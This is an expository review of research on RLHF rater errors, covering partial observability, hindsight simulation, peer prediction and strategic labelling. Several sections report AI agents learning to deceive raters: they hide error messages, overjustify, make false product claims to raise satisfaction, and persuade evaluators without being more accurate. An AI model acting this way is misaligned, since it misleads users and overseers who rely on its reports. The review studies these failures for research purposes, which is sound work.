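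When the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop. But the wary rater suspects that an agent that stops is hiding a failure. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting reporting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

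Making the rater more or less suspicious would not help in this second case. Stopping is the right choice whenever the chance of success is below a third, but ordinary RLHF never selects it. An agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while one that hides errors leaves it only when the installation fails and can otherwise show a success.

In a second example, the rater wants an agent to install NumPy, a Python library, using an installer that reports only errors. She can't tell a quiet success from an agent that never tried. The agent can prove that it succeeded by printing a long report, but she values that 1 point less than a quiet success. If the installation works half the time, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to skip it when she puts the chance of a quiet success above 30%, and to install NumPy and print the long report when she puts it lower. She wants a quiet installation,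 but RLHF never trains the agent to do one, because a quiet success looks the same to her as not trying, and trying can also end in a visible failure.

### Why one of two errors must appear

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each history:

- **Overestimation error** is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not.
- **Underestimation error** is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not.

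Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also look best to the rater, then the selected policy shows at least one of these failures compared with the optimal one. The proof rests on the fact that

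average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises average G_obs and lowers average G, so the difference between them grows. Overestimation must therefore have risen or underestimation fallen. The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a fixed rule for what the rater sees in each state. It classifies the ways training can go wrong but gives no estimate of how often it does.

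Poor visibility alone does not cause the trouble. Lang and colleagues point out that if the rater knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly, her average score for it would be correct even if she saw nothing. In the first CUDA case, a rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would know that a silent log meant failure. Her average score for hiding would fall to 3.0, and the agent would score higher with normal logging. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic because she would have to know the agent's policy precisely, and training keeps changing it.

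### What a developer could recover

The error arises partly because the developer assumes the rater saw everything. Suppose the developer instead knows B exactly and has unlimited labels. The learner can then recover the rater's score for every log, up to a constant, and has to infer the returns from those scores.

In the NumPy example, only the silent log has two explanations, a quiet success and an agent that stopped. The other logs contain the same states in different combinations, so the learner can use them to work out the value of stopping. The probabilities the rater assigns to the two explanations are also known, so the learner can then solve for the value of a quiet success.

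In the CUDA example, the learner can't determine the rater's values from her labels, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can add 100 to the value of success with suppression, subtract 100 from the value of success without it, and still predict every label correctly. It may therefore train the agent to suppress error messages.

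Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write **B** as a matrix of the rater's beliefs, and let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for single states into returns for whole histories. The labels determine the return function up to a constant and an element of

ker **B** ∩ im Γ.

Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that average to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every observation (ker **B**). When this set contains only zero, the labels determine the best policy. Otherwise, no algorithm can pick out the true returns without further assumptions. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the labels lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

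Lang and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated raters, in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the labels would leave some ambiguity in that case.

A developer would never know the rater's beliefs, B, exactly. Lang and colleagues show that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. However, beliefs differ between raters, and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest that a practical method should model what raters expect about the features they care about.

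### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop that suggestion. They describe a history by the strength of each feature that matters to the rater, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. For feature i, λᵢ is its true strength in the history, εᵢ is the strength the rater believes it has after seeing her observation, and Rᵢ is how much she values it. Then

true return = Σ λᵢ × Rᵢ, and rater's score = Σ εᵢ × Rᵢ.

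Suppose the features are "grasps the ball" and "is in front of the ball". The misleading clip has true strengths (0, 1), but the rater believes they are (1, 0) and gives the clip 10 points. An ordinary learner assigns those 10 points to being in front of the ball. If the learner is also given the rater's beliefs, it assigns them to grasping.

A belief model consists of the features, their true strengths, the rater's beliefs about those strengths, and any limits on what she could plausibly value. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if her scores leave only one possible return for each history. Completeness is guaranteed if every true list of strengths is a weighted sum of lists that she believes, each for some observation.

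One of their examples shows how a rater can make mistakes without making the model incomplete. She judges pieces of code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security flaws. She overlooks a security flaw in one piece and sees no flaws in the others. Her scores contain no information about how she values a flaw, so a return function that rewards flaws fits them perfectly.

The learner can correct for a flaw she missed if she also rates a piece in which she does notice one. She might give 3 points to valid code that looks safe to her and −7 to similar code with the flaw she noticed. The learner can then infer that a flaw lowers her score by 10 points and correct the score of the piece where she missed one from 3 to −7. A developer therefore doesn't need raters who catch every flaw. But raters do need to think they see each kind of problem in at least one case, unless the developer already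 knows enough about their values to infer how they would score it.

Lang and Forré illustrate such prior knowledge with a robot hand and a button on a 2 × 2 grid. The rater sees the scene only from below, so she can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images. A learner that allows any reward for pressing the button could give +1 in one position and −1 in its mirror image without changing her scores. This ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that she doesn't care how the scene is oriented.

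The developer would still have to know which features the rater uses, and she might not be able to list them. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can replace the true one. One belief model covers another if, for any values the rater might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and her scores. It may use entirely different features. If the covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the rater's scores will give the correct returns. However, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

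To build a covering model in practice, they propose using a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data. Inside such a model, each input becomes a long list of numbers. Previous research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of these numbers, so the list could take the place of the rater's features. The developer would

1. give one version of the model what the rater saw, and fit weights that predict her scores from its internal numbers;
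2. give another version the full history, and apply the same weights to score what really happened.

The version in the first step has to share the rater's blind spots. If it detects that the robot hand is only in front of the ball, it will again attribute her approval to the wrong thing. When the rater's mistakes come only from missing information, showing the model the same incomplete view may be enough. For mistakes of understanding, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

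They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it. One worry is that a model told to think like a rater may only imitate how a rater writes. They cite evidence that a model's activations can sometimes reveal that a statement is false even when its output presents the statement as true. Their guarantee also assumes that raters give numerical scores. Preference labels determine scores only up to a constant, and with the activations of a typical foundation model, that ambiguity could distort the inferred returns.

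### Foresight and hindsight

An alternative to modelling the rater's beliefs is to give her the missing information, which is harder when the results lie in the future. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating those results.

They consider a user who talks to an AI model and then acts on what it told them. Two quantities could serve as feedback on the conversation:

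- **Foresight value** is the user's expected utility according to their own beliefs after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value** is their expected utility according to a separate model of the world, called the world model, whose beliefs do not depend on what the AI told the user.

Suppose a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, and a customer who needs 8K buys it. The false claim has a high foresight value because the customer expects an 8K picture. Its hindsight value is low because the world model predicts that the claim still leads to the purchase, but that the customer gets a picture at the television's real resolution.

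Foresight value resembles the V in the bootstrapped return, except that the AI can raise it by talking. Liang and colleagues argue that training on foresight therefore encourages a model to create false hopes, and that training on hindsight removes this incentive.

Their procedure goes as follows:

1. The AI model answers a user who has some need.
2. The user, real or simulated, decides what to do.
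3. The world model simulates what happens next.
4. The rater sees the conversation and the simulated outcome, and gives feedback.
5. The developer trains the AI model on the feedback, with or without a separate reward model.

A simulation has to stop at some point, and the rater can't judge what would have happened afterwards. Suppose the reward per step can vary by at most 1, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues' bound then implies that stopping after 10 steps can distort the comparison between two outcomes by up to about 3.1 points, and stopping after 50 steps by up to about 0.05. The bound covers only the missing steps, and assumes that the rater sees the earlier ones correctly.

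### Three kinds of advice

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised customers about products, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight other features. Only the chatbot could see the table of facts. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

A choice that failed the requirement had a true utility of −1, and choosing nothing had a utility of 0. For a choice that met the requirement, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

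The training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, rather than from people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, and training used 10,000 comparisons per task.

For the shopping task, the researchers reported satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with a reward model on immediate feedback scored 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for true utility. With hindsight feedback, which took simulated outcomes into account, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Immediate feedback also lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, and hindsight feedback raised it.

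The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots with 200 people, who each handled one of ten scenarios. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
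| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study also separates beliefs from values unusually well, because the researchers told participants what to need from the product and these needs stayed the same between the two ratings. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 must therefore come mostly from what buyers learned about the product.

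People evaluated the finished chatbots, but the study does not show that training on human feedback would have produced the same chatbots. To check their artificial judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people disagreed. The judge probably approximates a typical shopper with a clear requirement well, but the raters in the socket example had no such requirement to check.

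### When the simulator is wrong

Hindsight feedback replaces the rater's prediction with the simulator's, which may also be mistaken. Liang and colleagues answer that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the AI told the user, so the AI has no incentive to distort its predictions. This requires the developer to prevent the AI's statements from influencing the simulator, for example by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

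They tested a weaker simulator, using the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own base model to predict outcomes. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. In this task, even a less accurate simulator removed most of the harm.

But a simulator can be consistently wrong, and training can exploit such an error even if the AI did nothing to cause it. If the simulator always assumed that cheap televisions had 8K resolution, the chatbot would learn to recommend cheap televisions. Such errors are unlikely in the shopping tasks, because a table lists what each product can do, but no such table exists for what happens to people who follow instructions for repairing a wall socket. If a simulator underestimated the risk of injury, every rater would become as confident as the one who put it at 5%, and their labels would agree because they shared the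 simulator's error.

The rater may also see too little of an accurate simulation. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the one at $950, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would show that the racks were adjustable, and a rater who saw nothing about the other dishwashers would have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that shows the rater all the relevant information afterwards, but few raters could expect that in practice.

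### Whether standard training has misled real raters

Lang and colleagues' agents exist in small simulated environments, and Liang and colleagues used an artificial judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) makes a more direct claim about people. It compares how accurately human evaluators judged models' answers before and after RLHF, on questions about long stories and on programming problems. It reports that training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. According to the paper, earlier studies set out to produce misleading models, whereas this behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Lang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence for the kind of deception they describe.

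Other researchers who had planned to build on the work later examined its code and disputed that the practices were standard. In the reading task, the program cut each story to about 480 tokens (pieces of words), which usually removed the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, without the story. When the needed information is missing, neither model can identify the right answer, so training can only make the argument sound more convincing. In the programming task, the program cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

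The critics re-ran one version of the reading task with the original code and reproduced the original result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The critics then switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy now rose along with reward, to about 70%. The original models had ended at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers.

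When the critics withheld the missing text again in their re-run, while keeping the newer model and the new prompt, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original result, and the critics did not test the new model and the new prompt separately. They also did not repeat the part with human evaluators, the version with a task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment.

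The original team maintained that the effect was unintended. They replied that popular training programs often cut texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. The critics objected that the paper mentions neither choice.

The reply about raters is reasonable, because people often judge answers without reading the source, as in the situation Lang and colleagues study. But it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer. To test whether training makes models choose persuasion over truth, a developer has to give them access to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that training can reward convincing nonsense when neither the model nor the rater has the facts, but it is weak evidence about what standard RLHF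 does.

The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments also avoid the main objection. Their chatbot could read the facts about the products in its table, and training on immediate feedback still led it to make false claims about them. But the researchers deliberately hid those facts from the judge, which was a language model.

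## Guessing what other raters or the developer would say

A rater can have all the facts and still choose an answer she does not prefer, because she is trying to guess what the developer, the other raters or the public would choose. This is a mistake in some rating jobs and what the developer wants in others.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers give raters, usually without saying which they mean. In the first, extension, raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the second, evidence, raters help the developer learn either a fact (is this dose of medicine correct?) or a community's views (would people find this joke offensive?). In the third, authority, raters decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public, so the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

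The table gives instructions and quality checks that suit each role on his account, and what the role implies about guessing.

| Role | Typical instruction | Suitable check | Should the rater guess what others think? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the developer's own labels, or between raters | Yes, what the developer thinks |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | No |
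| Evidence about community views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | Only if the question asks for it |
| Authority | Speaking for the community, how would you weigh helpfulness against harm? | Neither kind of agreement | No |

InstructGPT is one of Coyne's examples of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' own. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers gave raters about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. If a rater on such a project likes short answers but knows that the researchers like long ones, she should choose the longer answer. Her label then records a belief about other people, and it is a good label if that belief is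 true.

Coyne's main example is a 2022 project at Anthropic, where researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. They hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which depends on raters judging separately. If 11 raters each have a 60% chance of being right about a fact, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they all follow the same guess about what the others will say, the 11 labels give no more information than one label would.

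Community views are less straightforward, because a rater can provide evidence about them in two ways. She may be a good judge of what people think, or she may belong to a representative sample. Suppose 60% of a community finds a joke offensive. If 100 representative raters give their own views, about 60 will call it offensive. If they instead report what most people think, and all guess correctly, all 100 will call it offensive and the data won't show that a minority disagrees. Coyne recommends training on the percentage rather than the majority verdict when the target is a community standard, but the percentage is informative only if raters have given their own views.

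Guessing does the most damage when raters have the authority to decide. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions. If jurors from a minority group answer as they think the majority would, the developer gets only the majority's opinion despite including them.

Many instructions do not tell raters which role they have. The InstructGPT raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own. The Anthropic team also left its terms open, but it discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel. Coyne suspects that confusion about roles partly explains why raters often disagree, though he has no measurements and calls for experiments on how instructions change labels. If he is right,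 one dataset may mix raters' own preferences with their guesses about what the developer or the public would say.

### What a bonus for agreement does

Even a rater who is clearly told to give her own view may have a financial reason not to. Suppose she prefers answer A but expects 70% of the other raters to choose B. The developer compares her label with one from another randomly chosen rater and pays her 10 cents if they match. On average, she can expect to earn 3 cents by choosing A and 7 cents by choosing B, so an honest label costs her 4 cents. In general, an honest label costs her b(2q − 1), where b is the bonus and q is the share of raters she expects to disagree with her.

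Comparing her with more people makes this worse. Suppose the developer pays 10 cents for matching the majority of five other raters, and each independently has a 70% chance of choosing B. The majority will choose B about 84% of the time, so she can expect 8.4 cents for choosing B and only 1.6 cents for choosing A.

These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, but all of them expect B to be the popular choice. If they all choose the answer they expect to be paid for, B gets all 100 votes and their prediction comes true. A developer might take this high agreement as a sign of good data, even though it came entirely from a false belief about what the others preferred.

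Raters would probably differ in what they expect others to say, because people tend to treat their own opinions as a clue to everyone else's. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". The students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Some raters who prefer A will therefore think they are in the majority and answer honestly. An agreement bonus distorts the labels of raters who suspect they are in the minority, and Weaver and Prelec object to paying for popular answers for the same reason.

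### Questions with known answers

A developer can instead test raters on golden questions, to which it already has the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study this with a principal–agent model, the standard economic model of hiring someone whose effort you cannot see. The developer (the principal) sets the pay, and the rater (the agent) then decides how careful to be. She values money, dislikes risk, and finds each further increase in care more burdensome than the last. The developer uses her answers to n golden questions to estimate how careful she was, and pays a fixed bonus if the estimate is above a pass mark.

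If her level of care were fixed and safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing her by mistake would fall exponentially as the test got longer. But she can respond to the test. When a long test makes a careful rater almost certain to pass, she can relax a little and still be almost certain to pass. She therefore drifts towards the pass mark, where the result remains in doubt. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to

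1 / √(n log n),

and that in the worst case no choice of pass mark and bonus improves on this rate. Because the rater dislikes risk, the company has to pay her extra to accept an uncertain bonus. Its loss, compared with an ideal company that could see her effort directly, shrinks at the same rate. Increasing the test from 100 to 400 questions reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.3.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, finds a better scheme. If pay rises steadily with the test score instead of jumping at a pass mark, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the longer test reduces it by a factor of four. An all-or-nothing bonus does well only if raters must choose from a few fixed levels of effort, so that they cannot relax just slightly.

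The companion paper also explains why ordinary preference questions make poor tests. Let η be the share of questions the rater considers carefully, and suppose she flips a coin on the rest. Let p be the chance that a careful rater chooses A, and e the chance that the expert checking her work does. Then

chance that rater and expert agree = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2).

If p and e are both 60%, a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50%. If p and e are both 95%, the careful rater agrees about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four real datasets they examined, a company would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to reliably tell careful raters from careless ones. They recommend showing raters some questions twice and checking whether they give the same label, which doesn't require anyone else's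 opinion.

Golden questions should therefore have clear answers and look like the other questions, so that raters do not make an effort only on the test questions. The golden-questions paper selects the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. For most of the six datasets tested, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

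The researchers then compared these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, using 90 raters on the online platform Prolific. They divided the raters into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy between the two groups on the remaining questions was larger when the checks were golden questions, which is evidence that golden questions are better at identifying careful raters. Liu and colleagues suggest that golden questions also influence raters' behaviour, but comparing raters who passed with raters who failed cannot establish that.

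Neither paper addresses conformity. In both models, raters who make less effort label more randomly, so neither model includes a rater who works hard to predict the popular answer. Such a rater would do very well on golden questions, because the developer chooses the ones whose popular answer is easiest to predict. If the developer supplied the answers itself, the test would also reward guessing what the developer thinks. That is fine under extension, but under authority, representatives would learn to defer to the people they are supposed to instruct.

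### Do raters actually conform?

There is little direct evidence that paid raters give the answer they expect from the majority or the developer. The calculation above shows what a rater would do if she cared only about money, but real raters may not know how the developer checks their work, or may prefer to answer honestly for a few cents less.

Better evidence shows that small payments can distort answers in general. Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognized. Participants with no special incentive claimed to recognize 20% of the invented items. Those paid 10 cents for every item they said they recognized claimed 42%, even though the researchers had asked them to be honest. The paid participants still claimed only about 43 items on average, though claiming all 72 would have earned them almost $3 more. The payment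 rewarded the same answer for every item, so participants did not have to predict what anyone else would say.

Raters may also defer to the person asking. Ghafouri and colleagues review research on surveys in which people with no opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also find signs of unstable opinions in ratings of AI outputs. In one dataset, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But inconsistency is a poor measure of conformity, because a rater who always predicted the majority well could be perfectly consistent.

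### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check them. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and what percentage of people will give each answer? It then pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each answer k earns an information score,

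log(share of people who gave k / geometric mean of the shares predicted for k).

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and log is the natural logarithm. Each person also earns a prediction score,

Σ (actual share of k) × log(her predicted share of k / actual share of k), summed over all answers k.

This is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise, so she does best by predicting as accurately as she can.

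Suppose 60% of raters choose A. Those who choose A predicted that 50% would choose it, and those who choose B predicted 38%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 45%, so everyone who chooses A earns log(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29.

| Rater's choice | Actual share | Mean prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 44.8% | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
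| B | 40% | 54.5% | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.41 |

The raters who chose B lost, even though they may have been honest. Their incentives come from what they could expect beforehand, which depends on people treating their own opinions as evidence of what others think.

A rater who prefers A but expects 70% of raters to choose B predicts that A will get 30%. She expects raters who prefer B to predict less for A, perhaps 20%. The mean prediction for A should then be about 22.6%, so she expects A to be surprisingly common and to score log(0.30/0.226), or about 0.28. She expects the mean prediction for B to be about 77%, so B would get only 70% and score about −0.09. Allowing for her uncertainty about the exact shares would lower both scores but leave A ahead. An agreement bonus would reward her for choosing B, but the truth serum rewards her for choosing A, even though she expects to be outnumbered.

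The second question also separates her belief about other people from her preference, so the developer can see that she expected to be in the minority.

### When honesty is an equilibrium

Prelec proved that, under several assumptions, honest answers form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each person expects to do best by being honest if everyone else is.

- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and updates them by Bayes' rule in light of their own opinion.
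- People with different opinions end up with different predictions.
- The group is so large that one person's answers barely affect the totals.
- Everyone tries to maximize their expected score.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people meet these conditions. Under these conditions, two people with the same opinion should make the same prediction, but their predictions vary a lot. They also doubt that anyone's beliefs about public opinion are unaffected by their own opinions. The two-question format would make it easy to check whether people start from the same beliefs, but according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, no study has reported doing so.

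There are also dishonest equilibria, and according to the review, some of them give raters scores at least as high as the honest one does. Suppose everyone who prefers A says B, everyone who prefers B says A, and they all adjust their predictions to match. Their scores are the same as if they had answered honestly, but every label is false. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, point out that when the two scores have equal weight, the raters' totals always sum to zero, so an honest group scores no higher on average than a dishonest one.

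Despite these problems, the truth serum worked well in Weaver and Prelec's recognition survey. They told some participants that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third would earn $25 each. These participants claimed to recognize 14% of the invented items, while the control group claimed to recognize 20%. The figure was still 14% when participants could also earn 10 cents for every item they said they recognized. They recognized about as many real items as the control group did, so they had not just become more reluctant to say yes.

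Simply telling people that honesty paid might have produced this result. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people their actual payment after each item, and offered some of them 25 cents for each item they said they recognized. Without the truth serum, that offer raised claimed recognition of invented items from 24% to 55%. With the truth serum, the figure was 16%, and it fell as the survey went on, which suggests that people were learning from the payments. The theorem assumes a large group, but the scores favoured the same answers whether there were as few as ten respondents or more than thirty.

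The first experiment also shows how the truth serum can favor lying in a dishonest group. Among people paid only to claim recognition, a false claim to recognize an invented item would have earned +0.23 and an honest denial +0.08. If most raters on a project were already guessing what the majority would say, introducing the truth serum might not make honesty the better choice for an individual rater.

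Researchers running recognition surveys could check whether answers were honest because they knew which items they had made up. Preference labelling has no such check, so a developer who used the truth serum on preference labels could see that the labels had changed, but not whether they had become more honest. The truth serum also wouldn't suit projects that use extension, where the developer wants raters to set their own preferences aside. In those projects, the developer should ask raters directly what they think its policy requires.

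### Recent uses with language models

The truth serum is one of a family of methods called peer prediction, which score each report by comparing it with other people's reports. Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates a model by how much its answer helps another model predict a third model's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues use the truth serum to train a model not to give in to users who press a mistaken view. For each true-or-false question, they sample a group of answers, each with a prediction of the group's answers, and use the truth serum scores as the training reward. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

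Asking for predictions may not have been essential. Training without the prediction score removed the benefit, but a different peer-prediction method that never asks for predictions worked about as well. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the improvement comes from giving larger rewards for rarer answers. The respondents in this experiment were samples from one model, with the same training and prompt. Human raters have much less in common, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to the same rewards.

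Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a method for human comparisons, with RLHF as one of the intended uses. It needs only one label from each rater and no predictions. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Write s₁ = 1 if the first rater prefers A and −1 if she prefers B. Write s₂ = 1 if the second prefers C to B, s₃ = 1 if the third prefers C to A, and −1 for the opposite choices. The first rater's payment is

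s₁s₂ − s₁s₃.

If the other two raters' labels imply the order A, C, B, she gets 2 points for choosing A and loses 2 for choosing B. If they imply the order B, C, A, she loses 2 points for choosing A and gets 2 for choosing B. Otherwise she gets no points.

A rater who prefers A should think that C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If she puts these chances at 60% and 45%, she expects to earn 0.3 points by choosing A and to lose 0.3 by choosing B. If the other raters all ignore the answers when they choose, she can expect to earn nothing whatever she says, but an agreement bonus would pay in full when everyone ignores the answers and makes the same choice. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium. They also prove that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy, except the one where everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer,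 which pays the same.

They tested the method on 249 people's existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. When they computed payments from the real rankings, more than 75% of people earned a positive amount. When they replaced everyone's choices with coin flips, about half did. When they randomized only one person's choices, that person usually earned less than with their real choices. Nobody had been offered these payments when ranking the sushi, so the test shows that the method would have rewarded honest answers, but not that it would have produced them. The researchers had chosen a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, because the method assumes that raters have similar tastes.

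That assumption matters most for the raters whose answers an agreement bonus would distort. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and easy to use. If the method pays someone in the first group according to the labels of two people in the second, she can infer little about their preferences from her own, and she may do better by guessing what they would say. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for judging the quality of language models' answers but may fail for political opinions, where a developer would especially want to hear from people who disagree. They also assume that raters care only about their pay, not about which answer ends up ranked higher.

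## Choosing labels to steer the trained model

A rater may care more about the AI model than about her bonus. She might use it herself, or worry about the answers millions of people will get from it before an election. The peer-prediction schemes above assume that she cares only about her pay. A rater who wants to change the model will choose labels for their effect on it. That effect depends on how the other raters label and how the developer uses the labels, so her choices reflect her beliefs about both.

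### Exaggeration under a mean and a median

Suppose three raters each report how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. They want 40, 50 and 60, and the developer uses the mean. If everyone is honest, the setting is 50. If the third rater reports 90 instead, the mean is (40 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 60, which is what she wants. Her report depends on what she expects the others to report as well as on the setting she wants. If she had expected 50 and 60, she would have reported 70.

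The first rater can respond by shifting their own rating in the other direction. If both keep adjusting, they end up at 0 and 100, and the mean returns to 50. Neither has gained anything, but they now look far more divided to the developer than they really are.

Under the median, the result is 50 whether the third rater reports 60 or 90. She could change it only by reporting a number below 50, which would lower it. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules are strategyproof when each person has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far each rater's favourite setting is from it, so the result would still be 50 if the third rater really wanted 90.

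Most choices do not lie along a single line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies when voters may rank the options in any order and the voting rule does not rely on chance and can produce at least three different winners. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences under such a rule, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. The median rule avoids this result because it assumes people can have only certain kinds of preferences.

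### Why having two options does not keep raters honest

The theorem requires three possible winners, but a preference label has only two options. In a majority vote between A and B, a rater's vote matters only if the others tie, and then the option she votes for wins. Majority rule over two options is therefore strategyproof as long as voters know which option they prefer, as Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) note in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*. If a developer used each label only to decide which of those two answers to give, raters would have no reason to lie.

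The rater who worried about gas leaks chose between two answers about a socket. Because the reward model generalizes from each label to other cases, her choice also helped determine which model training would produce.

A rater can also steer the model by exaggerating the strength of her preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who prefers A by one point chooses it 73% of the time. If she chooses it every time, the developer will infer a stronger preference. A developer who tests raters by repeating questions would see this exaggeration as consistency and count it in her favour.

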